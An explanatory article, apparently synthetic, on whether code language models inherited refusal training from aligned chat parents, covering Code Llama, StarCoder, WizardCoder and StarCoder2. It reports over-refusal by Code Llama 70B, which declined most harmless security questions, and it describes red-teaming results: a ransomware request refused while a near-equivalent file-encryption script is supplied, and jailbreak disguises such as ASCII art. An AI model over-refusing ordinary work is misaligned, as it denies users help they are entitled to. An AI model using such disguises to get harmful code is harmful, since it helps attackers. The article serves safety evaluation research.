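# Which Code Language Models Inherited Safety Training from an Aligned Chat Model

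## Base models, chat models and where refusals come from

A code language model is a large language model that its developers have specialised for writing, completing and explaining computer programs. Well-known examples include Meta's Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and Alibaba's Qwen-Coder, whose weights anyone can download. Some code models had safety training before they were specialised, while others were not built, at any stage, from a model that had learned to refuse anything. When a code model writes malicious software at a user's request, a common explanation is that specialising on code wore away its safety training. People often overlook that this explanation can apply only to models that had such training.

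### From next-token prediction to refusal

Developers first pretrain a neural network on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) of text and code, teaching it to predict each token from the ones before it. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. If the text is a request for a keylogger, the model may continue it with a working program, more requests like it, or a forum moderator's complaint.

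The Allen Institute for AI publishes every stage of its Olmo models, which makes them a useful example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a "midtraining" run of 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, then a shorter run on long documents. Everything after that is post-training, which has three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from written pairs of requests and answers. In preference tuning, here done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model is given two answers to the same request and learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and is trained with a reward, often based on an automatic check, to produce answers that score well.

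Models learn to refuse during post-training because developers put refusals in the data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, reprints the composition of the recipe's post-training data, which includes about 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for preference tuning. The safety dataset CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of the examples (about 0.5%) and 2,203 of the pairs (about 1.5%), while a single collection of Python problems supplies 186,345 examples. Some safety data also comes from another dataset, WildGuardMix, but these proportions suggest how small a share of post-training data safety examples can be.

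A developer can also leave out safety training. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) took Olmo 3's instruction data, deleted every row derived from WildGuardMix and every reply that opens with a refusal, and kept the rest as ordinary instruction data. A model trained only on the rest would follow instructions but would have had almost no training in refusing them. Instruction tuning and safety training often happen in the same run, which is probably why people confuse them, but either can happen without the other.

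Many specialized code models go through one more stage, continued pretraining, in which an existing model is trained further to predict the next token on large amounts of code. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, trained the Llama 2 base model on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code (a trillion for the largest version). Nothing in this stage deliberately teaches refusal. Whether it can damage refusals depends on the checkpoint, or saved set of weights, it starts from.

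Base and post-trained models are less clearly separated than they used to be. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining to prepare for post-training, so Olmo 3 Base has already seen many requests with answers. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) varied only the last stretch of pretraining, using web text in one branch and safety text in another, then gave both branches identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It attributes a small capability gap between the finished models to that last stretch. It also reports an effect on refusals, but identifies no mechanism for that effect. Refusals generally come from post-training, but this result may be an exception. Some refusals recorded for base models are also unrelated to safety training.

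### Parents, siblings and misleading names

A model's parent is the exact checkpoint from which its training started, and two models with the same parent are siblings. Meta released Llama 2 as a base model and as Llama 2-Chat, which it further trained to converse and to decline harmful requests. The phrase "based on Llama 2" can describe a child of either. A child of Llama 2-Chat starts out with its parent's training to decline harmful requests. A child of the base model is Llama 2-Chat's sibling, so it doesn't inherit that training and starts out with almost no tendency to refuse.

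Olmo 3's developers made RL-Zero Code by applying reinforcement learning on programming tasks directly to Olmo 3 Base. Olmo 3 Instruct is on a separate branch, which went through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning on data that included safety examples. RL-Zero Code inherited none of this training because it does not descend from Instruct.

A code model's name rarely shows whether its parent was a base model or an aligned chat model. Two fine-tunes of Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 have names that suggest the wrong parent. The hosting page for *llama-3.2-1b-code-instruct* (2025) lists the parent as the base model, Llama-3.2-1B, which the developer tuned on 10,000 samples from a coding dataset. *Llama-3.2-1B Python Programmer*, by ctemplin, describes a Python model with no "Instruct" in its name whose parent is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Meta's aligned chat version.

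The word "base" is also unreliable. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing model weights, lists a model's parent under "Base model" whatever kind of model the parent is, so ctemplin's page lists an Instruct model there. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) also uses "base" in its formulas to mean the aligned model against which it compares everything else.

When a code paper describes a model as "aligned", it may mean only that the model does what the programmer asks, presumably including writing ransomware. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey by researchers at Alibaba, ByteDance and many other institutions, has a chapter called "Alignment" that covers supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks, multilingual and multimodal code, and reinforcement learning for better programs. Safety has its own chapter, three chapters later.

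### What counts as erosion

Safety erosion is a fall in refusals from parent to child. Let R be a model's refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that it declines. Then

E = R(parent) − R(child)

Both rates must come from the same prompts, the same judge (usually another language model, which marks each answer as a refusal or not) and the same prompt template, meaning the system instructions and markers that surround the request. A developer must also have trained the parent to refuse. Otherwise, E does not measure a loss of safety training, and it cannot be large if the parent has been identified correctly. R(child) cannot fall below zero, so E cannot exceed R(parent). If a base model happens to decline 8 requests in 100, E is at most 8 percentage points.

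The condition about judges matters because judges can score the same answers very differently. Han and Takahashi had three language models mark the same stored answers to measure how much a safety patch had raised the safety scores of a group of Llama fine-tunes. By majority vote, the patch gained 8.5 points. One judge alone put the gain at 12.1, and each of the other two found a loss of 0.1. Given this disagreement, a parent's refusal rate from one paper can't reliably be compared with its child's from another.

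*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) contains a case that meets the definition, because the parent model is known, it refused harmful requests, and the study used the same benchmark before and after fine-tuning. The aligned models initially complied with none of the harmful requests in the benchmark, HEx-PHI, giving an attack success rate of 0%. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples raised the rate above 52% in every alignment condition, even when the researchers chose the examples whose training signal conflicted least with safety.

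An invented family shows how the calculation goes wrong.

| Model | Training started from | Safety data | Refusals per 100 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | scratch | none | 8 |
| Chat | Base | yes | 92 |
| Code-1 | Base | none | 15 |
| Code-2 | Chat | none | 60 |

Code-2 is a child of Chat, and 92 − 60 = 32 points of real erosion. For Code-1 the tempting comparison is also with Chat, since Chat is the famous member of the family, and 92 − 15 = 77 looks far worse. But Chat is Code-1's sibling. Measured against its actual parent, Code-1 comes out at 8 − 15 = −7, so it refuses slightly more than the model it came from. The misleading figure splits into two parts:

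R(Chat) − R(Code-1) = [R(Chat) − R(Base)] + [R(Base) − R(Code-1)] = 84 + (−7) = 77

Safety training added the 84 points to Chat, and Code-1 never had them. Comparing two code models can mislead in the same way. Suppose that another code model trained from Base refuses 40 requests because a chatbot wrote its instruction data and left some refusals in. That is 25 more than Code-1's 15, but the difference shows only that the two developers used different data.

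A similar case appears in published figures. Han and Takahashi compare eight Llama-3.2-1B checkpoints with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using identical prompts, system prompt and judges. Their safety score rises as compliance with harmful requests falls, and they define degradation as the Instruct model's score minus the checkpoint's. They state that one of the eight is the pre-instruct base model. Its measured degradation is 17.5 points, although it has never been fine-tuned and the Instruct model was trained from it.

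Two more of the eight are almost certainly derived from that base model. They are the code-instruct model from the naming example above and Aegis-SFT-DPO, which ahczhg describes in *Llama 3.2 1B Aegis SFT DPO* as plain Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on 500 samples with a focus on content safety. The weights support this. At the layer that Han and Takahashi examined, both models differ from Instruct by 18.3%, exactly as much as the base model does, while the remaining five differ by 0.9% to 3.8%.

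Comparing a model with its correct parent can reverse the result. The code-instruct model scores 3.1 points below Instruct on safety but 14.4 points above its own base model. That gain may come entirely from learning to follow instructions, because the test harness used a system prompt that orders the model to refuse unsafe requests. Aegis scores 14.2 points below Instruct but 3.3 above its parent. The average safety degradation is 4.9 points across all eight checkpoints and 0.9 across the five that appear to be derived from Instruct. On requests for help with cyber-attacks, the eight average 4.8 points worse than Instruct, while the five average 5.6 points better.

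The 0.9 is not very reliable. Five checkpoints is a very small sample, and the three judges agreed unanimously on only about 22% of the answers for which Han and Takahashi report agreement. The maker of one of the five models also deliberately removed its refusals, yet its score drops by only 1.9 points, so either the removal barely worked or the score barely reflects it. Still, most of the apparent average loss on safety comes from three checkpoints that had no safety-trained parent.

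### The routes by which a code model comes to refuse

Refusals can reach a code model in several ways, or not at all:

- From an aligned parent. Training starts from a checkpoint that already refuses, and some of that behaviour survives in the weights. Erosion in the sense defined above can happen only here.
- From safety data that a developer adds later to an unaligned base. The examples may come from another model's safety training, as with Code Llama - Instruct. Rozière and colleagues use the word "inherit" for this, which is fair enough so long as the reader remembers that the inheritance came through data.
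- From the developer's own post-training, where a lab turns its code model into an assistant and writes its own safety examples or rewards for the purpose.
- By accident, when refusals sit unnoticed in web text or in instruction data that a chatbot generated.
- Not at all. The developer starts from a base model, tunes it on coding tasks and stops.

One model can combine several of these. Each round of fine-tuning also raises the question again, because a code model that has received safety training is itself an aligned parent of any model fine-tuned from it.

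The remedy for a code model that complies too readily depends on whether it was built from an aligned chat model or a base model. If the parent was aligned and the child lost its refusals, it makes sense to protect them during tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten synthetic harmful examples and found that the internal activations that mediate refusal weakened and shifted as attack success rose. It proposes preserving that structure while the model learns its new task. A child of a base model has little or no such structure to preserve, so the developer has to supply safety training.

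*How I Aligned Your Model* describes how to add safety training to a model. The researchers first run supervised fine-tuning on safety examples mixed with general instructions, because in the safety examples alone, short task requests are almost always paired with refusals. For the DPO step, they then have the model answer each harmful prompt three times, and once more under a system instruction that forces a refusal. If the three answers given without that instruction include both a refusal and an unsafe completion, the researchers use those two as a preference pair, with the refusal as the preferred answer.

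Han and Takahashi tested a patch that writes a refusal direction into the weights of related models without any training. A refusal direction is a direction in the aligned model's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The patch raised the plain Llama-3.2-1B base model by 6.1 points on their combined score for safety, cyber-misuse, over-refusal and general ability, but lowered the code-instruct model, which comes from the same base, by 2.0 points.

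## Code Llama and safety data added to an unaligned base

Meta built Code Llama from the Llama 2 base models, not from Llama 2-Chat, and added safety data to only one of its three variants, at the end of training. Code Llama complies with requests for help in cyberattacks more often than Llama 2 does, but not because training on code removed Llama 2-Chat's refusals, since Code Llama's weights never contained them. Rozière and colleagues describe the training stages in enough detail to trace the source of Code Llama's own refusals.

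### Three variants, one with safety training

Code Llama started from the base Llama 2 models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. These had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, of which only 80 billion were code. Their continued pretraining used 85% code, 8% text about code, and 7% general text to help them retain ordinary language ability. A shorter stage then trained them on sequences of 16,384 tokens so that they could work with long files. The result is plain Code Llama, a base model that completes code.

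Code Llama - Python is also a base model. After the code training, Meta trained it on another 100 billion tokens, three quarters of them Python. Meta trained only Code Llama - Instruct to answer users' requests and to decline some of them. This took about 5 billion tokens of instruction data, around 1% of the amount used in the smaller models' code training.

Meta trained the 70B models months after the others and branched them differently. It built the Instruct version on Code Llama - Python 70B, which had scored better on average than plain Code Llama 70B across several programming languages.

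| Model | Training started from | Training added | Safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B, 13B, 34B | Llama 2 base | 500B tokens, mostly code | none |
| Code Llama 70B | Llama 2 base | 1T tokens, mostly code | none |
| Code Llama - Python | Llama 2 base after code training | 100B tokens, mostly Python | none |
| Code Llama - Instruct 7B, 13B, 34B | Code Llama | about 5B tokens of instruction data | yes |
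| Code Llama - Instruct 70B | Code Llama - Python 70B | instruction data | yes |

A report that "Code Llama" wrote a keylogger shows little about whether safety training failed until we know which variant wrote it, because the plain and Python models had no safety training.

For comparison, Meta also fine-tuned Code Llama - Python 34B on 15,000 "unnatural instructions", apparently with no safety data, but never released the result. This model solved 62.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard test of short Python functions, against 41.5% for Code Llama - Instruct 34B. The two started from different models and were trained on different coding examples, so safety data can't explain the whole difference. However, Rozière and colleagues report that their instruction set prioritised safety and that longer fine-tuning on it tended to degrade coding. Outside developers who fine-tune the base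 Code Llama or Code Llama - Python also start without safety training.

### RLHF V5 and the word "inherit"

The Instruct models' safety data comes mainly from "RLHF V5", a proprietary dataset that Meta collected for Llama 2 over several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a model using a reward learned from people's preferences. Each example in the dataset is a dialogue of several turns between a user and an assistant.

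Thousands of the examples are for supervised fine-tuning. Millions more come from rejection sampling, in which a model generates several answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developers keep a high-scoring answer as a training example. Some of the dialogues teach helpfulness and others teach safety, but Rozière and colleagues do not give the ratio. Their safety section describes fine-tuning on outputs from Llama 2, "including adversarial prompts with safe responses", and on prompts that address risks specific to code. The prompts about code are the most likely to have taught the model to refuse malware requests. It is unclear how many there were, or whether they were already in RLHF V5 or were new for Code Llama.

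The rest of the instruction data had little to do with refusal. RLHF V5 contained few programming tasks, so the team had Llama 2 70B generate 62,000 interview-style questions and removed the duplicates. Code Llama 7B then wrote unit tests and ten candidate solutions for each question, and the team kept the first solution that passed, which left about 14,000 examples. These are very unlikely to include refusals, since a refusal does not pass unit tests. The team also took 6% of the training mix from the original code data and 2% from the general text, to stop the model forgetting what it knew.

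Rozière and colleagues write that RLHF V5 "enables Code Llama to inherit Llama 2's instruction following and safety properties". They later say of the same step that "we somewhat distillate Llama 2-Chat", which is more exact. Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another, and it can transfer a behaviour without copying any weights. Code Llama - Instruct inherited its safety behaviour through data, learning to refuse from examples of Llama 2 behaving safely.

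Code Llama's refusals did not depend on the Llama 2 weights. If Meta had trained StarCoder, a code model from an unrelated project, on the same instruction data, it would presumably have learned to refuse as well.

Code Llama inherited general competence in language and programming from the Llama 2 base weights, but its safety behavior came from Llama 2-Chat's training data. An identical 7B model trained from scratch on the same code-heavy data ended at the loss (prediction error) that Code Llama 7B had reached about halfway through training, so starting from Llama 2 saved roughly 240 billion tokens.

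### What Meta's safety tests measured

Meta ran three automatic safety benchmarks on the 7B, 13B and 34B models. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions, and the score is the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative. In ToxiGen, a model is prompted with sentences about 13 minority groups, and a classifier counts the toxic continuations. BOLD measures how positive or negative a model's text is about different groups of people.

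The same tests on Llama 2 allow a comparison of each base model with its tuned version, in both families:

| Test and size | Llama 2 → Llama 2-Chat | Code Llama → Code Llama - Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 33.29 → 57.04 | 26.19 → 31.46 |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 41.86 → 62.18 | 33.29 → 36.84 |
| TruthfulQA, 34B | 43.45 → 67.20 | 34.64 → 47.37 |
| Toxic output, 7B | 21.25% → 0.00% | 22.64% → 0.04% |
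| Toxic output, 13B | 26.10% → 0.00% | 22.45% → 0.01% |
| Toxic output, 34B | 21.19% → 0.02% | 17.62% → 0.00% |

The borrowed safety data reduced toxicity about as well as Llama 2-Chat's own training, but it did much less for truthfulness. The 34B Instruct model scores 19.83 points below Llama 2-Chat on TruthfulQA. Code training had already put the base model 8.81 points behind before any safety training. The other 11.02 points arise because tuning added 12.73 points to Code Llama and 23.75 to Llama 2. Some of this may be forgetting, since a model just trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of code may know less about health and law, but none of it is a loss of refusals.

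None of the three benchmarks includes requests for malicious code, so good results on them may not predict whether a model will refuse such requests. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, separate requests for harmful information ("explain how a keylogger works") from requests for a working program. They cite their own unpublished tests of thirteen code models, in which each model's refusal rates for the two kinds of request differed by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

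Two other parts of Meta's evaluation bear on malicious code. One was red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Twenty-five Meta employees, including specialists in malware and offensive security, took part in three exercises. They paid particular attention to "dual intent" prompts, which ask for code with both harmless and harmful uses. The model refused to help write ransomware, but it complied when a tester asked for a script to encrypt every file in the user's home directory. That script does much of what ransomware does, but people might also reasonably want it for privacy. The example suggests that the model had learned to react to stated intent, and a model can do little more than that with a single ambiguous request.

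Some of the specialists doubted that any of this mattered much with 2023 models. One said that scripts and compiled malware are easy to find online and that writing the code is not usually the barrier. The testers also found limited evidence of false refusals, such as refusing to answer "Can you tell me how to kill a process?", a routine question about stopping a program. Meta published no refusal counts from these exercises, so they show that the model refused some malware requests but not how often.

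The other relevant test used prompts red teamers had written to elicit malicious code, some blunt and some lightly disguised. The team scored answers from Code Llama and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) with the safety reward model Meta had built for Llama 2 70B. Code Llama's answers tended to score as safer, and Rozière and colleagues conclude that their Instruct models are safer than ChatGPT.

That conclusion depends heavily on the reward model used as the judge. A reward model had also selected the rejection-sampled answers in RLHF V5. If it was the same model or a close relative, Code Llama, unlike ChatGPT, had trained on answers chosen by its judge or a similar model. The team says elsewhere to take its helpfulness comparison "with a grain of salt" because it relied on Llama 2's reward model, and the same caution applies to safety. The safety result also can't be used to calculate erosion, because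 it is a distribution of reward scores, not a refusal rate.

### CyberSecEval and the sibling comparison

*Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark from Meta, did compare Llama 2 and Code Llama models on requests for help with attacks. It tested seven models from these two families and the GPT family. Half of the benchmark tests for security flaws in the code that models write for ordinary requests, which is separate from refusal. The other half measures "cyberattack helpfulness".

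For this half, offensive-security engineers wrote three kinds of sentence fragments by hand: openings such as "As a security tester", contexts such as "write code that", and attack techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They combined the fragments into prompts and used Llama-70b-chat to make the prompts more varied. The final set had 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten attack categories. Every model answered each prompt three times.

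A pattern matcher first identified the refusals. Llama-70b-chat then described the implications of each remaining answer for an attack, and CodeLlama-13b classified the answer as malicious or not. Bhatt and colleagues checked 465 answers by hand and found that 94% of the answers the pipeline marked as harmful were harmful, and that it caught 84% of the harmful answers.

The seven models complied with 53% of the requests on average (52% in the results section of the same paper). The Code Llama models complied more often than the Llama 2 models. Bhatt and colleagues chart the rates for individual models but don't state the size of the gap between the families in the text. They suggest that Code Llama complies more because it is better at coding and "possibly" because it received less safety conditioning.

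Their measure cannot separate the two explanations. It counts an answer as harmful only if it would help an attacker, so a model that tries to comply but writes useless code scores the same as one that refuses. Llama 2 was much worse at coding and may have looked safer partly for that reason. A follow-up paper, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), restates the original hypothesis with coding ability as the only cause, omitting safety conditioning but reporting no experiment that would have ruled it out.

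Neither explanation is erosion, since plain Code Llama is Llama 2-Chat's sibling and Code Llama - Instruct is strictly its niece. With R again for the refusal rate, the difference between the two tuned models breaks down as

R(Llama 2-Chat) − R(Instruct) = [R(Llama 2-Chat) − R(Llama 2)] − [R(Instruct) − R(Code Llama)] + [R(Llama 2) − R(Code Llama)]

The first bracket is the increase in refusals from Meta's chat training of Llama 2, and the second is the increase from Code Llama's instruction data. Only the third bracket could include refusals lost by specialising in code, and it cannot exceed R(Llama 2), the refusal rate of a base model. A large gap between the tuned models would therefore have to come mostly from the first two brackets, which would mean that one round of safety training increased refusals more than the other.

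A weaker version of the erosion claim is still possible. Code training may have made the same safety data less effective. The TruthfulQA results would fit that idea, but the toxicity results would not. Meta could have tested it by training Llama 2 base on the same 5 billion tokens of instruction data and comparing the resulting model's refusals with those of Code Llama - Instruct. The ablations in the Code Llama paper, which change one part of the recipe at a time, cover the starting weights, infilling, long contexts and the self-generated programming data, but not the safety data.

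### Why the 70B model refuses so much more

MalwareBench, a set of 320 hand-written requests for malicious code, provides refusal rates, which the earlier tests lack. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Code Llama - Instruct 7B refused 54.38% of the benchmark's direct requests and the 70B version refused 89.69%. The paper did not test Llama 2-Chat or plain Code Llama, so its results cannot be used to measure erosion or to compare Code Llama - Instruct with those related models. The refusal rates of the two Instruct models differ by 35 percentage points, although their safety training was nominally the same.

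The gap in refusal rates between the 7B and 70B models is probably real. Li and colleagues also disguised the requests with eleven jailbreak methods and had three language models judge the answers. The judges' estimates of the 7B model's refusal rate ranged from 39% to 59%, but all three put the 70B model's rate 24 to 33 percentage points higher.

When the 7B and 70B models did not refuse, they usually supplied the malicious code requested. MalwareBench scores a refusal as 0 and an answer from 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (complete, working malicious code). The 7B model averaged 1.63 over all direct requests, or about 3.6 per request answered. The 70B model averaged 0.39, or about 3.8 per request answered. The refusals are harder to interpret, since CodeGen-350M, a tiny code model with no safety training, has a recorded refusal rate of 65.63% on the same requests, higher than that of Code Llama -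 Instruct 7B.

Li and colleagues looked in Meta's paper for the reason behind the 70B model's strong results. They credit RLHF V5, with its millions of examples of helpful and safe behaviour, and repeat the claim that Code Llama inherited Llama 2's safety. They also cite the proportions of code and text in the continued pretraining data, which have no obvious connection with whether a model refuses requests.

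RLHF V5 is a good explanation of why both models refuse, but it can't by itself explain why one refuses much more than the other. Rozière and colleagues describe a single instruction recipe for the Instruct models, which includes RLHF V5, so something else must differ between the two.

Size may explain the difference, because a larger model may learn a more general rule from the same refusals. The jailbreak results give this some support. When Li and colleagues used ArtPrompt, which disguises words as ASCII art, the 7B model refused 21% of the time and the 70B model 77%. For requests wrapped in code, the figures were 20% and 73%. The smaller model may have learned to refuse little beyond requests that resemble those in its training data. But on one method, which plants examples in the prompt, the 7B model refused 98% of the time and the 70B model 86%. Li and colleagues also found that larger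 models in a family are not reliably safer. In their tests, Qwen-2.5-Coder refused less at 32B than at 7B.

The difference in code training between the Code Llama models is evidence, though not proof, against the idea that specialising in code makes a model resistant to safety data. Code Llama 70B saw twice as many tokens in its main code stage as the 7B model, and its Instruct version also descends from the Python branch. If the idea were right, the 70B model should have been harder to teach, although being ten times the size could have hidden such an effect.

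Meta may also have changed how it trained Code Llama 70B. Rozière and colleagues write that they used "roughly the same methods" as for the smaller models, and their safety benchmark tables include no model larger than 34B. Adding a few safety examples, or training longer on the same ones, could have raised refusals considerably and still been consistent with the paper.

*CyberSecEval 2* gives some reason to suspect a change of this sort. In its tests from March and April 2024, CodeLlama-70b-Instruct avoided helping with cyberattacks far more often than the earlier Code Llama models, and almost as often as the leading models of the time. It also refused 70% of harmless prompts that sound suspicious, such as questions a network administrator might ask, while several other models refused fewer than 15%. Meta's red teamers had found only limited evidence of false refusals, but they were probably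 testing the smaller models, since the 70B came out months later.

A model that refuses most legitimate security questions will also refuse most malware requests, so part of the 89.69% probably reflects a general reluctance to discuss security. The two results come from different prompt sets, and Young and Moody warn that refusal rates from different sets measure different things, so the difference between the two rates isn't meaningful. A direct check would be to run Llama 2-Chat at 7B and 70B on both sets, alongside the matching Code Llama - Instruct models. If the chat models showed the same gap, the likely cause would be size; if they didn't, it would more likely be something Meta did differently when it trained the 70B.

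## The StarCoder line and instruction tuning for code

No model in the StarCoder line descends from an aligned chat model. Its developers trained the first model from scratch on code, and other teams then turned it into coding assistants with data meant to raise coding scores. These models had no safety training to lose, so they are a useful test of the claim that specialising in code makes models comply with harmful requests.

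### StarCoder's training and its licence

BigCode, an open research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released StarCoder in 2023. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes two stages of training, both of which teach the model to predict tokens. The first stage used one trillion tokens to produce StarCoderBase, which has 15.5 billion parameters. The data came from The Stack, a public collection of permissively licensed GitHub code, and covered 86 programming languages along with GitHub issues, code changes and notebooks. About a fifth of the tokens were ordinary language, mostly documentation and discussion. The second stage trained StarCoderBase on 35 billion tokens of Python to produce StarCoder.

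Before releasing the version of The Stack that StarCoder used, the project removed 654 files that a malware detector had marked as unsafe. By comparison, the training set contains about 20 million Java files alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other malicious code may remain and that StarCoder "might be able to generate malware". Removing such files may make a model slightly worse at writing malware, but it gives the model no examples of refusing to write it.

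The second measure is the licence, which forbids using StarCoder to create or spread malware, including ransomware. BigCode took most of the licence's restrictions from an earlier language-model project and added some for harmful uses specific to code generation. The restrictions also cover modified versions of the model, so they bind anyone who fine-tunes StarCoder. However, the licence does not affect what the model generates when someone asks for a keylogger.

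The safety tests in the StarCoder paper cover social bias and toxic language. On 10,000 prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, a classifier marked 0.42% of StarCoderBase's continuations as toxic, compared with 0.74% for Meta's first 13B Llama model. StarCoderBase had no safety training, so a low toxicity score is poor evidence that a code model has learned to refuse anything.

Li and colleagues leave red teaming and any "robust safety layer" to whoever deploys StarCoder. They also found that a suitable prompt could make the model act as a technical assistant without any instruction tuning. A deployer could use that prompt to tell the model to decline malware requests, but a model fine-tuned from StarCoder would not inherit the instruction because it would not be part of the weights.

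### How Evol-Instruct works

WizardCoder-15B is a child of StarCoder. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, a paper from Microsoft and Hong Kong Baptist University, adapted a method called Evol-Instruct, in which a language model rewrites training tasks to make them harder. Their version for code works as follows:

1. Start with Code Alpaca, a public set of about 20,000 coding instructions with answers.
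2. Give each instruction to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, and ask for a slightly harder version. The prompt suggests one of five methods: add a constraint, replace a common requirement with a rarer one, require more steps of reasoning, include faulty code as a distraction, or set stricter demands on time and memory.
3. Have GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the new task.
4. Combine the new examples with the original set and all earlier rounds, fine-tune the code model on them, and test it on separate programming problems. Repeat from step 2 until the test score falls.

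One of the paper's examples begins with a request for a MongoDB query that finds every item in the category "clothes". The first round adds a requirement to exclude anything made by Nike, and the second adds a price range of 100 to 500. The task becomes harder, but nobody would have a reason to refuse any version of it.

Scores peaked after three rounds, when the set held about 78,000 examples. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 steps of 512 examples, so the model saw each example 1.3 times on average. Examples were limited to 2,048 tokens, so the fine-tuning used at most 210 million tokens, or about 0.02% of what StarCoder had already seen. It raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 33.6% to 57.3%.

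Fine-tuning very likely also made WizardCoder more willing to answer. Each training example starts with a fixed instruction to write a response that "appropriately completes the request", followed by a task and an answer. Plain StarCoder might continue a request for a keylogger with a licence notice or a bug report. WizardCoder was trained on about 100,000 examples in which an attempt at the task follows the request, so it will probably attempt the keylogger, and its better coding makes the result more likely to work. This makes it more dangerous than StarCoder, even though fine-tuning removed no safety training.

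Nothing in the procedure would have taught it to refuse:

- The five methods change how difficult a task is, and none of them raises the question of whether someone should do it. Luo and colleagues call the faulty code an "adversarial sample", but it is there to mislead the model about the solution.
- The paper describes one data filter, which removes training examples that closely match the benchmark problems. GPT-4 compares each benchmark problem with the five most similar training examples and rejects any that match.
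- The stopping rule depends on coding scores. If a round had taught the model to decline tasks, its score would probably have fallen and the developers would have stopped there.

BigCode left safety measures to developers who built on StarCoder, and the WizardCoder paper describes no attempt to add any. The paper doesn't discuss harmful requests, and its benchmarks all measure coding.

### One brand, several parents

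Luo and colleagues trained the 15B version of WizardCoder from StarCoder and the 34B version from Code Llama - Python 34B. The 34B version therefore descends from the Llama 2 base model, not from Llama 2-Chat.

*Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024), a survey, lists WizardCoder models at 7B, 15B and 34B and wrongly gives StarCoder as the base of all three, which contradicts the WizardCoder paper's account of the 34B model. The same survey notes that the developers of OctoCoder, another code assistant, reported results for a 16B WizardCoder, although no 16B version had been released. They probably meant the 15B model, since its 15.5 billion parameters can be rounded to either 15 or 16.

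The survey's error makes no difference to the question of erosion, because both possible parents were base models.

The same pattern appears in other coding assistants. A later 33B WizardCoder is generally described as a fine-tune of DeepSeek-Coder's base model. Magicoder is usually said to have one version built on Code Llama - Python and another on a DeepSeek-Coder base model, and OctoCoder is usually traced to StarCoder. If these accounts are right, none of the three projects started from a model with safety training, so any refusals would have to come from the fine-tuning data or from something the base models learned by accident.

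### StarCoder2 and the meaning of "self-aligned"

BigCode's second generation of models did not start from StarCoder's weights. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes new models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. The project started with 67.5 terabytes of raw data and reduced it to a training set of about 3 terabytes, or more than 900 billion tokens.

BigCode then made an instruction-tuned version, StarCoder2-Instruct, by fine-tuning the model on instruction data it had generated itself. BigCode calls this process self-alignment, but "alignment" here means following a programmer's instructions. A base model that has never learned to refuse is unlikely to write many refusals, and without ChatGPT as a teacher, the data could not pick up refusals from it by accident either.

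*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Code* (Deatc, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, shows how such a model can behave. Deatc wrote 200 prompts with openly harmful aims and gave them to eight models. The prompts covered cyberattacks (73), attacks on machine-learning models (51), biased code (40) and phishing (36). Deatc deliberately left out malware. He set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and labelled each answer by hand as harmless, harmful, or harmful with a warning.

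| Model | Harmless | Harmful with a warning | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 91% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 59% | 27.5% | 13.5% |
| "CodeLlama" 34B (Phind) | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 48% | 18% | 34% |
| Mixtral | 43.5% | 45% | 11.5% |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 16% | 40% | 44% |
| StarCoder 2 15B | 1.5% | 0.5% | 98% |

StarCoder 2 gave a harmless answer to three of the 200 prompts and a warning on one other. The thesis calls the model "self-aligned", which better fits StarCoder2-Instruct, but cites the paper on the base models, so the exact checkpoint is uncertain. This uncertainty hardly affects the question of erosion, since neither the base model nor the self-generated instruction data is known to have included safety training.

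Deatc notes that BigCode had filtered personal information and malware out of the training data and correctly concludes that this was not enough to make the model harmless. Better filtering would probably not have produced refusals either. CodeGemma, which did best, is a Google model unrelated to StarCoder 2, and Deatc credits its results partly to safety filtering and red teaming. The 89.5-point difference in their harmless rates therefore can't be read as a loss of safety in StarCoder 2.

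The developer of Dolphin-Mixtral, a general-purpose chat model, filtered its training data to keep it "uncensored". It still declined or gave a warning on 56% of the prompts, against 2% for StarCoder 2, which seems never to have been as cautious.

The study is limited because one person labelled all the answers and each model answered each prompt only once. Unlike CyberSecEval, it also counts willingness to help whether or not the code would work, so the 98% does not measure practical danger. Deatc thought most of the attacks would be easy to defend against. Even so, the gap between StarCoder 2 and CodeGemma is too large to be the result of a few mistaken labels.

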